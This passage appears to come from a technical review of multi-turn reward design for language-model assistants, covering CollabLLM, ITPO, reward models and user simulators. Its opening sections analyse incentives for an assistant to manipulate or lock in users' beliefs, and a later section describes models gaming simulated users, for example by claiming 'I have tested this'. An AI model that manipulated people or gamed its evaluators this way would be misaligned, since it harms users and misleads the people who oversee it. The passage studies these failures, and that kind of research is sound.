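Final reward creates an incentive to influence users even over a single step. Showing Bob a conspiracy theory converts him, and he then rates that choice 100, while doing nothing earns 0. Carroll and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF resembles this objective, because annotators judge a reply after it has had the chance to persuade or flatter them. An overall rating at the end of a conversation has the same weakness on a larger scale, whereas a thumbs-up after each reply is closer to real-time reward. Users who give ratings after seeing the consequences have more information, but this does not undo any change in their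 preferences.

Real-time reward can favour changes that no version of the user wants. In another of their examples, a person originally rates inaction 5 and influence 0, but after being influenced rates them 25 and 20. Both versions prefer inaction by 5 points, but the system earns more by influencing the person at every step except the last, because the influenced version rates both actions higher. The equivalent for a chat assistant would be to make its users more generous raters.

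Initial reward can lock people into the preferences they started with, although later changes of mind can't raise the score. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the optimal policy is to keep him one, and to convert him back if he changes his mind. A therapy chatbot with this objective would encourage unhealthy thinking that a patient endorsed in the first session, even if the patient would later have questioned it.

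Initial reward can also favour influence that makes the user unhappy. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet. An assistant encourages him to write, but living as a poet changes him, and he comes to hate that life. His new self gives a reward of −10 at every step, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his original self would have approved.

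CollabLLM's fixed goal comes closest to initial reward. It protects against persuasion, but it also penalises the model if a user decides halfway through, for good reasons, to write something else. This matters little for a maths problem with one correct answer, but more for someone using the conversation to work out what they think.

ParetoUD, one of Carroll and colleagues' proposals, allows influence only when every version of the user finds the result at least as good as inaction. For example, suppose someone can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. If they and both of their future selves prefer either career to staying stuck, the system may encourage either choice. It isn't allowed to show Bob conspiracy theories, because his natural self objects. But a single objecting version can block a change that most people would welcome.

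Carroll and colleagues show that rewards alone don't determine which changes in a user are welcome, using a personal trainer app with almost the same structure as the conspiracy example. When Diana is tired, she rates a nudge to exercise −100 and being left alone 10. Once she is energised, she rates each further nudge 100. With a horizon of at least three steps, nudging her earns more total reward than leaving her alone, and the same is true of influencing Bob. Yet many people would approve of the nudge and object to the conspiracy theories. An objective that uses only the rewards and how the user changes must treat two cases with identical numbers the same way, so developers have to decide which kinds of change they consider legitimate.

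A developer can also penalise influence without forbidding it. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, do this for a recommender with an unlimited horizon. Its cost falls with engagement and rises when opinions become extreme, when they move away from where they would have settled without recommendations, and when the recommendations are strong. For one user and one topic, the cost at each moment is

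−e·x·u + p·x² + d·(x − x₀)² + r·u².

Here x is the user's opinion (0 is neutral), u is the recommendation, and x₀ is the opinion the user would have settled on without the system. The designer chooses the weights e, p, d and r. Engagement is the product x·u, so it is highest when a user with extreme opinions receives extreme content.

The recommendation with the lowest immediate cost is u = e·x/(2r). With this recommendation, the terms in x² add up to (p + d − e²/(4r))·x². The penalties outweigh engagement if

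p + d > e²/(4r).

With r = 1 and e = 2, p + d must be greater than 1. If the designer doubles the weight on engagement, p + d must be greater than 4. Mariano and Frasca prove that a condition of this kind makes the whole system stable, even though the recommender plans over an unlimited future. When engagement has too much weight, opinions can grow without limit, or there may be no optimal recommendation.

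Stability here does not rule out influence. The penalty on extreme opinions gives the recommender an incentive to move users towards neutral, including users who formed a strong opinion on their own. With p = d and no reward for engagement, the penalty is lowest when a user's opinion is halfway between x₀ and neutral.

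## Experiments on longer rollouts and helpfulness

Wu and colleagues trained language models with rollout windows of several lengths to test whether longer windows make the models more helpful. Other researchers have found different ways to credit a reply for later turns, but most also changed the reward or the amount of computation.

### CollabLLM on three simulated tasks

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, on 500 simulated conversations for each of three tasks. Depending on the task, the user wants an article that matches one published on the blogging site Medium, a function that passes a set of tests, or the answer to a hard competition maths problem.

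All four trained versions use the multiturn-aware reward with w = 2. The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) version imitates the highest-scoring replies. The two direct preference optimisation (DPO) versions learn to prefer the higher-scoring of two replies, and the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) version uses the score as a reward in reinforcement learning. The two baselines are the original model and the same model prompted to ask clarifying questions.

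The table gives the results on 100 articles, 600 coding problems and 200 maths problems. BLEU measures how closely the wording of the document matches the target, on a scale of 0 to 100. Tokens is the number of tokens the model writes per conversation, in thousands. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rates interactivity, also out of 100.

| Measure | Original | Prompted | SFT | PPO | Offline DPO | Online DPO |
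|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: BLEU | 32.2 | 35.0 | 35.2 | 38.5 | 36.4 | 36.8 |
| Documents: tokens | 2.49 | 2.18 | 2.21 | 2.00 | 2.15 | 2.00 |
| Documents: interactivity | 46.0 | 62.0 | 68.0 | 78.0 | 82.0 | 92.0 |
| Code: pass rate (%) | 9.3 | 11.0 | 11.7 | 14.0 | 12.3 | 13.0 |
| Code: tokens | 1.59 | 1.51 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.31 |
| Code: interactivity | 22.0 | 33.7 | 42.0 | 40.7 | 46.7 | 52.0 |
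| Maths: accuracy (%) | 11.0 | 12.5 | 13.5 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 16.5 |
| Maths: tokens | 3.40 | 2.90 | 2.88 | 2.59 | 2.40 | 2.37 |
| Maths: interactivity | 44.0 | 46.0 | 58.0 | 52.0 | 50.0 | 60.0 |

Averaged over the three tasks, the online DPO model has an 18.5 per cent higher task score and 46.3 per cent higher interactivity than the prompted model, and it uses 13.3 per cent fewer tokens. The relative gains in task score look large partly because the baseline scores are so low. In maths, the 32 per cent gain means the model solved 33 problems out of 200 instead of 25. If the two results are treated as independent samples, the standard error of this 4-point difference is nearly as large, at about 3.5 percentage points. It is more persuasive that all four trained versions beat the prompted model's task score on all three tasks.

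These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the reward horizon, because the original model received none of the training. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, wrote the assistant's side of the pre-generated training conversations, so some of the improvement may come from learning to write like it.

### Changing the window

A second experiment comes closer to isolating the horizon, but it covers only document editing. Wu and colleagues trained six models with different rewards. Three of the rewards look only at the current reply:

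- a language model's judgement of how helpful the reply is;
- task success alone;
- task success combined with the token penalty and the engagement score, which is the multiturn-aware reward at w = 0.

The other three models were trained with the multiturn-aware reward at window sizes w = 1, 2 and 3. Only the models with w = 0, 1, 2 and 3 share a reward and differ just in window size.

Wu and colleagues report BLEU scores between 36.5 and 37.3 for all six models. The models used between 1,840 and 2,190 tokens per conversation, and their interactivity scores ranged from 54 to 70. Wider windows generally gave better results, and immediate rewards gave worse results than multiturn-aware ones.

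The effect on the finished document was small. The original model scored 32.2 in the main experiment, 4.3 points below the lowest of the six scores. The choice of reward, including its horizon, accounts for at most 0.8 of the 5.1 points between the original model and the best of the six, or about a sixth. This estimate is rough because the models in the two experiments may differ in other ways, but it suggests that most of the improvement came from something the six models had in common.

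The choice of reward made more difference to how the conversations went. The model that used the fewest tokens used 16 per cent fewer than the one that used the most, and interactivity varied widely between models. Part of this difference must come from what the rewards contain, since the helpfulness judgement and task success alone include neither a token penalty nor an engagement score.

Longer windows also use more computation. With three simulated futures per reply, scoring one reply at w = 2 takes six simulated user messages and six further model replies. At w = 3 it takes nine of each. Wu and colleagues chose w = 2 because it balanced the gains against the extra computation. A fairer test of the horizon would give the w = 0 model the same amount of computation, for example by letting it choose among more candidate replies.

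### What 201 people thought of it

Wu and colleagues also recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for paid online tasks. Each person wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with help from an anonymous assistant, which was randomly chosen from the original model, the prompted model and CollabLLM. Participants had at least eight exchanges with the assistant and gave ratings from 1 to 10.

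CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6 per cent. People spent 10.4 per cent less time with it than with the original model, and 15.6 per cent less than with the prompted model, which often asked unnecessary questions. Document quality improved mostly at the top of the scale. The share of participants who rated their document "very good" rose from 39.3 per cent with the original model to 56.9 per cent with CollabLLM, while the share who rated it at least "good" rose only from 88.5 to 91.4 per cent.

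Participants also rated the interaction every three turns. Ratings of the original model fell between the sixth and ninth turns, while ratings of both CollabLLM and the prompted model rose over the conversation. CollabLLM's ratings were higher throughout, but the prompted model's rise shows that instructions alone can keep people from losing patience in a longer conversation.

This study is the strongest evidence that CollabLLM helps people, because the judges were real users. *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations* reports that they wrote shorter messages than the simulated users and changed direction unexpectedly more often. But no participant used a model trained on immediate rewards, so the study compares CollabLLM as a whole with an untrained alternative and can't show that the longer horizon caused the improvement. Participants also rated documents they had helped write, which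 is a weaker test of quality than ratings from independent readers.

### More questions, including unnecessary ones

A model that learns to ask questions may ask too many. Wu and colleagues took the online DPO model trained on coding and tested it, without further training, on Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short stories. In one story, a child visits the zoo with their grandparents and then goes home. The question "Where did they go when they left?" is ambiguous, because it could refer to leaving the zoo or to the grandparents leaving the child. The test scores only whether the model asks for clarification when a question is ambiguous and answers directly when it is clear, not whether the answer is correct.

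| Model | Asks when the question is ambiguous | Answers directly when it is clear | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 95.6% | 55.5% |
| Original Llama-3.1-8B | 16.3% | 90.4% | 53.3% |
| CollabLLM | 52.8% | 72.3% | 62.6% |

CollabLLM asked for clarification on about 53 per cent of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16 per cent for the original model. But it also asked for clarification on 28 per cent of the clear questions, compared with 10 per cent for the original.

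The average in the last column weights ambiguous and clear questions equally, but in practice one kind may be much more common. If asking an unnecessary clarifying question is as bad as failing to ask a needed one, CollabLLM chooses correctly more often than the original model only when more than a third of users' questions are ambiguous. For an assistant that mostly receives clear requests, this training would make it worse at choosing whether to ask.

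Wu and colleagues acknowledge on their project page that asking is not always better than answering, and that repeated questions without progress waste the user's time. In principle, the token penalty discourages such questions. The test included no model trained at w = 0, so it can't show whether the longer window caused the extra questions. The engagement score may have caused some of them.

### Separating the horizon from the content of the reward

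CollabLLM's reward includes a language model's judgement of engagement, and the guidelines for rating interactivity give top marks to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions". The 46.3 per cent rise in interactivity is therefore weak evidence of helpfulness, because training directly rewarded something very similar. As in the NLTK example, the engagement score can favour asking a question even at w = 0. nano-verl's *Recipe* for CollabLLM, a set of training scripts that other developers can adapt, weights interactivity and accuracy equally.

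*CollabSciReM* (2026) provides more evidence that the content of the reward matters. It adapts CollabLLM to scientific conversations and uses a three-part reward for the conversation's quality, structure and science. Its ablation study trains Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with one part of the reward removed at a time.

Removing the science part lowered accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, from 31.7 to 29.6 per cent, while the number of tokens hardly changed. It also lowered accuracy on TheoremQA, which requires applying theorems, from 17.5 to 15.9 per cent. Removing the conversational part did not reduce accuracy on single questions, but it lowered the score for multi-turn scientific dialogue from 7.15 to 6.92.

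A CollabLLM model trained with the same weights scored 22.7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, the same as the original model and below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among the four options. Its replies were 1.5 to 2.1 times as long as CollabSciReM's. Rewarding later turns evidently does not teach a model science unless part of the reward checks the science. However, GPQA-Diamond has no later turns, so this result is weak evidence of how useful CollabLLM is in a long scientific discussion.

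### Rewards for finished conversations

CollabLLM followed earlier methods that also gave replies credit for later turns. Shani and colleagues, who train on preferences between whole conversations, tested their approach with one model acting as a teacher and another as a student. It did better than single-turn RLHF when a language model compared the resulting conversations. In their car-dealer experiment, training on preferences between conversations worked as well as training directly on the sale price.

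REFUEL, a method that Gao, Zhan and colleagues introduced in 2024, samples two replies at the same point in a conversation and continues both to the end. It then trains the model to predict the difference in reward between the two. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way did better in long conversations than a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Language models again simulated the users and judged the conversations.

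Wang and colleagues keep the horizon fixed and vary only how much of the reward each turn of a conversation receives. The reward comes at the end of the conversation and measures success at maths tutoring, document writing or medical diagnosis. Every method they compare uses this reward without discounting, so all of them count the whole conversation.

Their own method, ITPO, trains a second language model to predict the final reward. It starts as a copy of the model being trained. During training, it makes the replies from successful conversations more probable and those from unsuccessful ones less so. The score of a turn is the sum, over its tokens, of

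β · log(probability under the second model / probability under a fixed reference model),

where β is a constant. A turn with a high score is thus one that the second model associates with success. The normalised version of ITPO then divides the final reward R among the turns. Turn k, with score S_k, receives

R · exp(S_k/η) / Σ exp(S_j/η),

where the sum runs over all turns j. The temperature η controls how unequal the shares are. A very small η gives everything to the turn with the highest score, and a very large one gives every turn the same share. With η = 1, R = 1 and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the three turns receive 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

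The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each conversation with others that start from the same prompt.

| Division of credit | Maths accuracy (%) | Documents (BLEU) | Diagnosis score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.8 | 25.0 | 25.5 |
| Full reward to every turn | 29.1 | 37.4 | 65.1 |
| Random shares | 30.0 | 37.8 | 63.2 |
| Shares chosen by a judge model | 28.9 | 42.3 | 66.8 |
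| Normalised ITPO | 32.5 | 44.8 | 69.2 |

On documents, normalised ITPO scores more than 7 BLEU points higher than giving every turn the full reward, although both have the same horizon. Better credit assignment can therefore improve a model considerably without lengthening the horizon. This makes rollout experiments harder to interpret, because simulating the future of each reply also changes how precisely training can credit that reply.

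The size of the gain varies. In maths, Wang and colleagues report a 34.4 per cent improvement over the full-reward method on a combined score that subtracts about five points per thousand tokens. More than half of this comes from shorter replies. With PPO, which also trains a value function, normalised ITPO raised maths accuracy by only 0.3 points. Unlike the full-reward method, ITPO also needs computation to train a second model.

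All these conversations were with simulated users, and automatic measures or language models scored them. People checked only the division of credit among turns. Three experts picked the best and worst turn in each of 32 conversations, and normalised ITPO agreed with 48 of their 64 choices. Random guessing would agree with 16 on average.

### Reward models that read several turns

A reward model can take a whole conversation into account without looking ahead. *MUSIC* (Li, Zhang et al., 2025) argues that ordinary preference data teaches reward models little about long conversations, because the two conversations in a pair usually differ only in the last turn. It generates pairs that differ over as many as five turns. In the worse conversation, a hidden prompt tells the assistant to invent a related but different request at every turn and answer that instead of the user's request.

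They added 31,000 such pairs to about 73,000 ordinary ones and trained a reward model based on Gemma-2-9B on the combined set. The baseline was a second reward model trained only on the ordinary pairs. Both models trained for 2,500 steps with 64 pairs per step, so the difference between them comes from the data and not from longer training, although generating the new pairs took extra computation.

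To compare the reward models, Li and colleagues ran conversations of three turns. At each turn, an assistant wrote two, four or eight possible replies, and the reward model picked one. Conversations built from the new reward model's picks won more often than those built from the baseline's, and the lead generally grew with the number of replies. On RewardBench, a test of mostly single-turn comparisons, the new model's accuracy rose from 85.7 to 87.2 per cent.

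This test uses a rollout window of w = 0, which simulates no future turns, so the improvement comes from taking better account of earlier turns. For example, a reply that contradicts something the assistant said two turns earlier can lose points. Gemini 1.5 Pro generated the training pairs, played the user and judged the conversations, with no human evaluators, so the result may partly reflect that model's preferences.

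### Combining frequent and rare feedback

A score for a whole conversation arrives less often than a score for each reply, and feedback such as a subscription renewal arrives less often still. *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (Rastogi, Saito and Joachims, 2025) uses the frequent feedback to learn a small set of reasonable policies and the rare feedback to choose among them. In a numerical example, the frequent feedback can determine 49 of a policy's 50 parameters, so learning the last one takes about 98 per cent less of the rare feedback than learning all 50.

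One experiment used five-turn conversations with simulated users, such as a child or an expert. The simulated user rated each reply, and a language model judged at the end whether the user was satisfied with the whole conversation. An upper-level policy chose how to balance helpfulness against harmlessness for each type of user, based on the final judgement. This produced higher satisfaction than using the same balance for everyone. Optimising each reply separately could make the conversation worse, because some harmful replies seemed acceptable on their own.

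Unlike the fixed policies, the upper-level policy learns from the whole conversation and can adapt to the user. The experiment does not separate the effects of these two advantages, so a policy that adapted to each user but learned only from single replies might also have done better than a fixed balance.

In another simulation, Rastogi and colleagues extended the horizon beyond a single conversation. A system recommended types of food, with rewards for immediate engagement, weekly return visits and a third, still slower outcome. A policy trained on engagement alone did poorly on both slower outcomes, while the policy trained on all three rewards did best on the slowest, with little loss on the others. The simulation's design made a result like this likely, because the reward for return visits depends on both relevance and variety, whereas the engagement reward measures only relevance. A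 policy trained on engagement alone is therefore not rewarded for variety.

### Diminishing returns and influence

None of these experiments shows where longer windows stop helping. Wu and colleagues tested windows only up to w = 3, and their training conversations about documents averaged just 4.6 turns. For an opening reply, w = 3 already covers most of such a conversation, so a longer window would add little, even if it might help in longer conversations. The other methods each use a fixed number of turns or the whole conversation, so their results can't show whether the benefit levels off or declines as the window grows. The benefit also depends on the task. In *Iterative Policy Optimization*, adding a learned value for later turns improved results in two kinds of negotiation but made almost no difference in two others.

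These studies also didn't measure whether training changed what users want or believe. The sale price in the car-dealer experiment comes closest, because it records how much the model got another party to pay, but that party was a language model. The simulated users in CollabLLM and ITPO keep the same goal throughout the conversation, and those in the food experiment have fixed preferences that a policy can discover but not change. A model could therefore score well in these settings and still influence real users if it had the opportunity.

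The training method itself can reward a model for influencing people. To explain the multiturn-aware reward, Wu and colleagues use a scene from the television series *Friends* in which Rachel asks Joey where he grew up. He mocks the question, but it leads him to open up. They suggest that an evaluator could measure success by whether Joey becomes more romantically engaged. The reward would then depend on changing the other person, as in the car-dealer experiment.

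One participant in the 201-person study praised CollabLLM for "making you think of things you never thought of", which suggests a more welcome kind of influence. Before the conversation began, Wu and colleagues asked everyone to write down some ideas for their document in notes the assistant could not see. Comparing these notes with the finished documents, across the three assistants, would give a first measure of how much each one changed what people set out to write.

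## How errors in simulated users limit the rollout length

The stability theorems assume that the controller's model of the system is exact. A language model playing a user is not an exact model of a person, so each further simulated turn adds error as well as information about a reply's consequences.

### How errors build up

Suppose a simulator behaves unrealistically in 5 per cent of turns, for example by accepting code that a real user would have found broken. If these errors are independent, the probability that a rollout of w turns contains no errors is 0.95ʷ. The probability is about 90 per cent at w = 2, 77 per cent at w = 5 and 60 per cent at w = 10.

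Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because one unrealistic message leaves the simulator with an unusual conversation to continue, which makes further errors more likely. Many errors are also harmless, such as an odd phrase that doesn't affect the outcome. The formula therefore roughly estimates how often a rollout stays realistic, but it is a weaker guide to how wrong the rollout's score is.

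Even an error-free simulator gives noisy estimates, because the same reply can lead to many different conversations. If each turn adds the same amount of independent noise to the total reward, the variance of the total grows in proportion to w. CollabLLM averages three simulated conversations at w = 2. The same precision at w = 10 would take fifteen conversations, each five times as long, or 25 times as many simulated turns. Averaging more conversations also doesn't correct systematic errors, such as overestimating a reply's reward because simulated users are too easy to please.

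Training also tends to reinforce replies that exploit the simulator's faults. A reply can score highly without being helpful if it triggers a reaction that no real user would have. If simulated users accept any answer that ends with "I have tested this", the model will eventually write that sentence, and training will reinforce it. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, add that as the model changes, it steers conversations away from the kind the simulator learned from and towards those where the simulator is least reliable. A longer window gives the model more turns to reach such conversations.

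A model has one less way to exploit its score when the score doesn't depend on the simulated user's reaction. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trains customer-service agents and counts a task as solved only if the final database matches the target. A simulated customer who is too easily satisfied can't change that result, but one who volunteers too much information can still make the task easier.

Accurate one-step predictions do not guarantee good long plans either. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of a world model for navigation, whose one-step errors differ by a factor of seven. The more accurate versions planned better at short horizons, but at the longer horizon the two most accurate did worse than random actions because their plans overshot. The versions also differed in how much context they used, so accuracy may not have been the cause.

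### When a shorter horizon gives better decisions

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, distinguish two discount factors. The first, δ_eval, is part of the problem and determines how much later rewards really matter. The second, δ, is the one the planner uses, and it may be smaller. The planner estimates how the world responds from n observations of each action in each state, then adopts the policy that would be optimal if the estimate were correct. With probability at least 1 − p, the resulting loss compared with the truly optimal policy is at most

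R_max · (δ_eval − δ) / [(1 − δ_eval)(1 − δ)] + [2R_max / (1 − δ)²] · √( ln(2|S||A||Π_δ| / p) / (2n) ).

R_max is the largest possible reward per step, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. |Π_δ| is the number of policies that could be optimal under at least one model of how the world responds, with the rewards and δ held fixed.

The first term is the loss from using too short a horizon. It equals R_max times the difference between the effective lengths 1/(1 − δ_eval) and 1/(1 − δ), so it is zero when δ equals δ_eval.

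The second term is the loss from relying on an inaccurate model, and it grows with δ for two reasons. Errors accumulate over a longer horizon, which produces the factor 1/(1 − δ)². The policy also depends more on the model's predictions as the horizon grows. At δ = 0, the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, regardless of those predictions. When δ is close to 1, almost any policy is optimal under some model, so chance patterns in a small data set can make a bad policy look best. Jiang and colleagues compare this to overfitting, in which a flexible statistical model fits the noise in its data.

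More data reduces the second term, but only in proportion to 1/√n. Doubling the effective length multiplies 1/(1 − δ)² by four, so the planner needs at least sixteen times as much data to keep the term from growing.

The bound is too loose for calculating the best horizon, but experiments confirmed the trade-off. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten states, two actions and δ_eval = 0.99. In a typical problem, the loss fell and then rose as the planner's δ increased. On average, the best δ was well below 0.99 for every data set size they tried, and it increased with more data.

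In another experiment, the planner had an exact simulator but could sample only a limited number of futures before each decision. It again performed best at an intermediate planning depth, and the best depth increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 100,000. Sampling noise alone can therefore make a shorter lookahead better.

The theorem concerns errors from having too few observations, so it does not directly cover conversations with simulated users. A language model playing a user may be consistently too patient, and more samples from the same simulator would not correct that. The trade-off should still apply, so the best window would depend on how accurate the simulator is. Wu and colleagues' choice of w = 2 may be too long for a worse simulator and too short for a better one.

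### Judging a simulator by the assistants it trains

Suh and colleagues measured how much the choice of user simulator matters by training copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen assistant that differed only in the simulator used. One simulator was a 14-billion-parameter language model with a role-playing prompt from CollabLLM. Another was the same model fine-tuned on the user messages in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Conversations ran for up to five exchanges, and two judge models scored each conversation as a whole.

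They then asked 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each participant saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side for at least five turns and picked the better one each time. Participants chose the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator over the untrained one 58.1 per cent of the time, and over the one trained with the role-playing simulator 57.3 per cent of the time. The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator was not measurably better than the untrained one, winning 50.6 per cent of comparisons, with a confidence interval from 46.5 to 54.9.

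Real users were more satisfied with CollabLLM than with its untrained baseline. The two results are compatible because CollabLLM used a different reward and also learned from conversations in which GPT-4o wrote the assistant's replies.

Judge scores from simulated conversations, here out of 100, would have given a misleading picture of the role-playing simulator:

| User in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-playing user | Trained with fine-tuned user |
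|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |

With the role-playing user, the two trained assistants look equally good. With the fine-tuned user, they are almost ten points apart.

Conversation length had a similar effect. Suh and colleagues compared the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to one trained with role-playing users that opened with real first messages. The gap between the two assistants grew with each turn when the fine-tuned simulator played the user, but stayed roughly constant when the role-playing simulator did. Longer tests with the role-playing simulator would therefore not have exposed the weakness.

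Giving the role-playing simulator more realistic prompts improved the assistant trained with it, but fine-tuning the simulator helped more. On WildBench, a test built from real user requests, the assistant trained with the basic role-playing simulator beat the untrained one in 55.4 per cent of cases. Adding real opening messages and varied personas to the prompts raised this to 61.3 per cent, while training with the fine-tuned simulator raised it to 68.4 per cent. A larger fine-tuned simulator increased the win rate to 75.0 per cent, whereas a larger role-playing model made no significant difference.

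The choice of simulator mattered most in creative writing, role play and editing, and made no significant difference in maths and coding, where success depends mainly on solving the problem. This suggests simulating further ahead for some tasks than for others. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that does this for general reinforcement learning. The method learns how much model error accumulates around each state and plans further ahead where there is less. In the paper's experiments, this made learning significantly more efficient.

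Suh and colleagues did not vary the rollout length, so their results can't show how the best window changes with simulator quality. They suggest starting short rollouts from many points in real conversations. If each simulated turn has a 5 per cent chance of error, two simulated turns after eight real ones are free of errors 90 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for ten simulated turns. However, the model may not learn strategies whose benefits take more than two turns to appear.

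### Simulators trained to pass as people

*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter simulator to write messages that a judge model can't tell from a real person's. The judge sees the person's earlier messages, the real reply and the simulated one, and scores from 1 to 7 how likely the simulated one is to be real. The reward stops increasing at 5, because in early trials the simulator learned to write messages that seemed more human to the judge than the real person's did.

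Participants in a 360-person test mistook the simulator's chat message for the real one 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a simulator trained to match the content of the real reply and 49 per cent for one with fine-tuning only. On Reddit comments, the three scored 50, 52 and 41 per cent respectively. Perfect imitation would score 50 per cent, so the 57 per cent is not clearly an improvement in realism and may reflect a milder form of the problem that the cap was meant to prevent. Participants judged only one message at a time, following a real conversation, so the test does not measure how errors build up over a rollout.

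Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, judge whole conversations. Their simulator, UserLM-2.0, earns rewards for conveying every part of its task and for evading a detector of simulated users. With a fixed detector, the simulator learned to evade detection within 75 training steps by writing longer messages and having shorter conversations, so Gul and colleagues retrain the detector every 25 steps.

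The evaluation of UserLM-2.0 counted a conversation as valid if the simulated user covered at least 80 per cent of the task, ended the conversation itself, avoided basic faults such as copying its instructions, and fooled at least one of three detectors. By this measure, 46.2 per cent of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, compared with 14.1 per cent for the best earlier simulator, the fine-tuned one from Suh and colleagues, and 80.2 per cent for real conversations.

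The validity of simulated conversations fell from 91 per cent for tasks with one part to 13 per cent for tasks with seven, an average relative drop of 28 per cent for each additional part. The corresponding figures for real conversations were 88 and 82 per cent. Tasks with more parts usually need longer conversations, so simulators seem least reliable where a long window would be most useful.

### Simulators that rate the assistant

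People don't always say what they think of a reply. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) trains a simulator to produce a private thought and a rating from 1 to 5 before each message. Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred the thoughts and ratings in the training data from WildChat conversations.

They compared these ratings with the ratings people gave in 909 tutoring and writing conversations. The correlation was 0.38 for the 4-billion-parameter simulator and 0.24 for a prompted model of the same size. At 27 billion parameters, it was 0.38 for the simulator and 0.34 for the prompted model, and the difference was not statistically significant.

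The simulator's ratings can also serve as the reward in training. An assistant trained this way met 41.4 per cent of the requirements on WildBench, up from 28.8 per cent before training. With the same simulator and a separate judge model, it met 41.1 per cent, and with the other simulators, between 39.8 and 40.6 per cent. The differences between these training setups are small, but using the simulator's own ratings cut computation by more than half.

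The assistant learns to maximise its average rating over the conversation, a form of what Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. More turns would add more immediate reactions but would not show how the user later feels about the advice.

### Simulating difficult users

Models prompted to play users are often too cooperative. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) found that a GPT-5.5 agent completed 63.6 per cent of customer-service tasks with real users, but 82.4 to 84.4 per cent when three leading models played the user.

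MIMESIS is a 9-billion-parameter simulator trained on human conversations, some of which include people's accounts of why they wrote a message and what they thought of the reply. It was also trained to reproduce 13 behaviours found in real users, such as withholding their criteria, gradually changing their requirements and refusing to answer clarifying questions. It scored 65.7 on a broad benchmark of simulation ability, slightly above Claude Opus 5 at 64.9. On a test of how closely whole conversations match real ones, MIMESIS scored 94.0 and Claude Opus 5 scored 80.6.

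Phan and colleagues then trained one agent with MIMESIS as the simulated user and another with GPT-5.5, and tested both with nine other simulators. The MIMESIS agent did better with all nine, averaging 29.5 points against 26.1. Using the simulator's private thoughts to coach the agent raised its average to 31.1. Every user in this comparison was simulated, so the results are weaker evidence of usefulness to people than the study by Suh and colleagues.

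### When the user's description already contains the outcome

Developers often control a simulator with a description taken from a finished conversation, such as "an easily frustrated customer". *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi et al., 2026) shows that such a description can reflect the original assistant's behavior. For example, the customer may have been frustrated only because the assistant was unhelpful.

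In one example, one product leads to a purchase 80 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent. The original assistant recommended each equally often, so half of its conversations ended in a purchase. A simulator trained on these conversations, each labelled "buys" or "doesn't buy", still produces purchases half the time when a new assistant always recommends the better product, even though real users would buy 80 per cent of the time.

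The problem gets worse as conversations get longer. An evaluator could try to correct the results by weighting each simulated conversation, but if every turn contributes a variance of at least η, the variance of the weights after T turns is at least (1 + η)ᵀ − 1. For η = 0.1, this lower bound is 0.6 after five turns and 5.7 after twenty.

This may also affect the user goals in the study by Suh and colleagues, because a language model derived those goals from summaries of complete conversations. If the original assistant gave someone the idea of writing a poem instead of an essay, the simulated user may have the goal of writing a poem from the start. The simulation would then treat a result of the assistant's influence as a fixed preference.

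Tennenholtz and colleagues propose either describing the simulated user only by what was true before the conversation or updating the user's state at every turn. The state can include mood, mental effort and a changing goal, and a separate profile can determine how the state changes in response to the assistant.

### Changes in the user that simulators leave out

Long-run influence depends on changes that outlast a single reply. The table lists four of them and the closest feature in these simulators.

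| Change | Closest feature | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Changing goals and moods in the design by Tennenholtz and colleagues; changing requirements in MIMESIS | Evidence that an assistant's arguments change simulated beliefs as they change real ones |
| Growing reliance | Earlier messages from the same person in the simulator by Wang, Zhang and colleagues | Any effect of the assistant on later conversations |
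| Regret | Private ratings in the simulator by Naous and colleagues | What the user thinks after acting on the advice |
| Leaving for good | A signal that ends the conversation | Whether the user ever comes back |

The simulators capture changes of belief only partly. A language model playing a user can change its stated opinion during a conversation, but none of these studies tests whether it does so for the same reasons as a person, or as easily. Chandra and colleagues' simulated user does update its belief, but it is a mathematical model with only one. None of the simulators models growing reliance, regret after acting on advice, or permanent departure. In the CollabLLM prompt, the simulated user gives the same signal whether it reaches its goal or gives up.

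If a simulator leaves out these changes, the reward can't reflect influence that works through them, however long the rollout. In the spreadsheet example, fostering reliance overtook clarifying at w = 4. If the simulated user never becomes reliant, clarifying still scores higher at w = 100, and the developer sees no sign of a problem.

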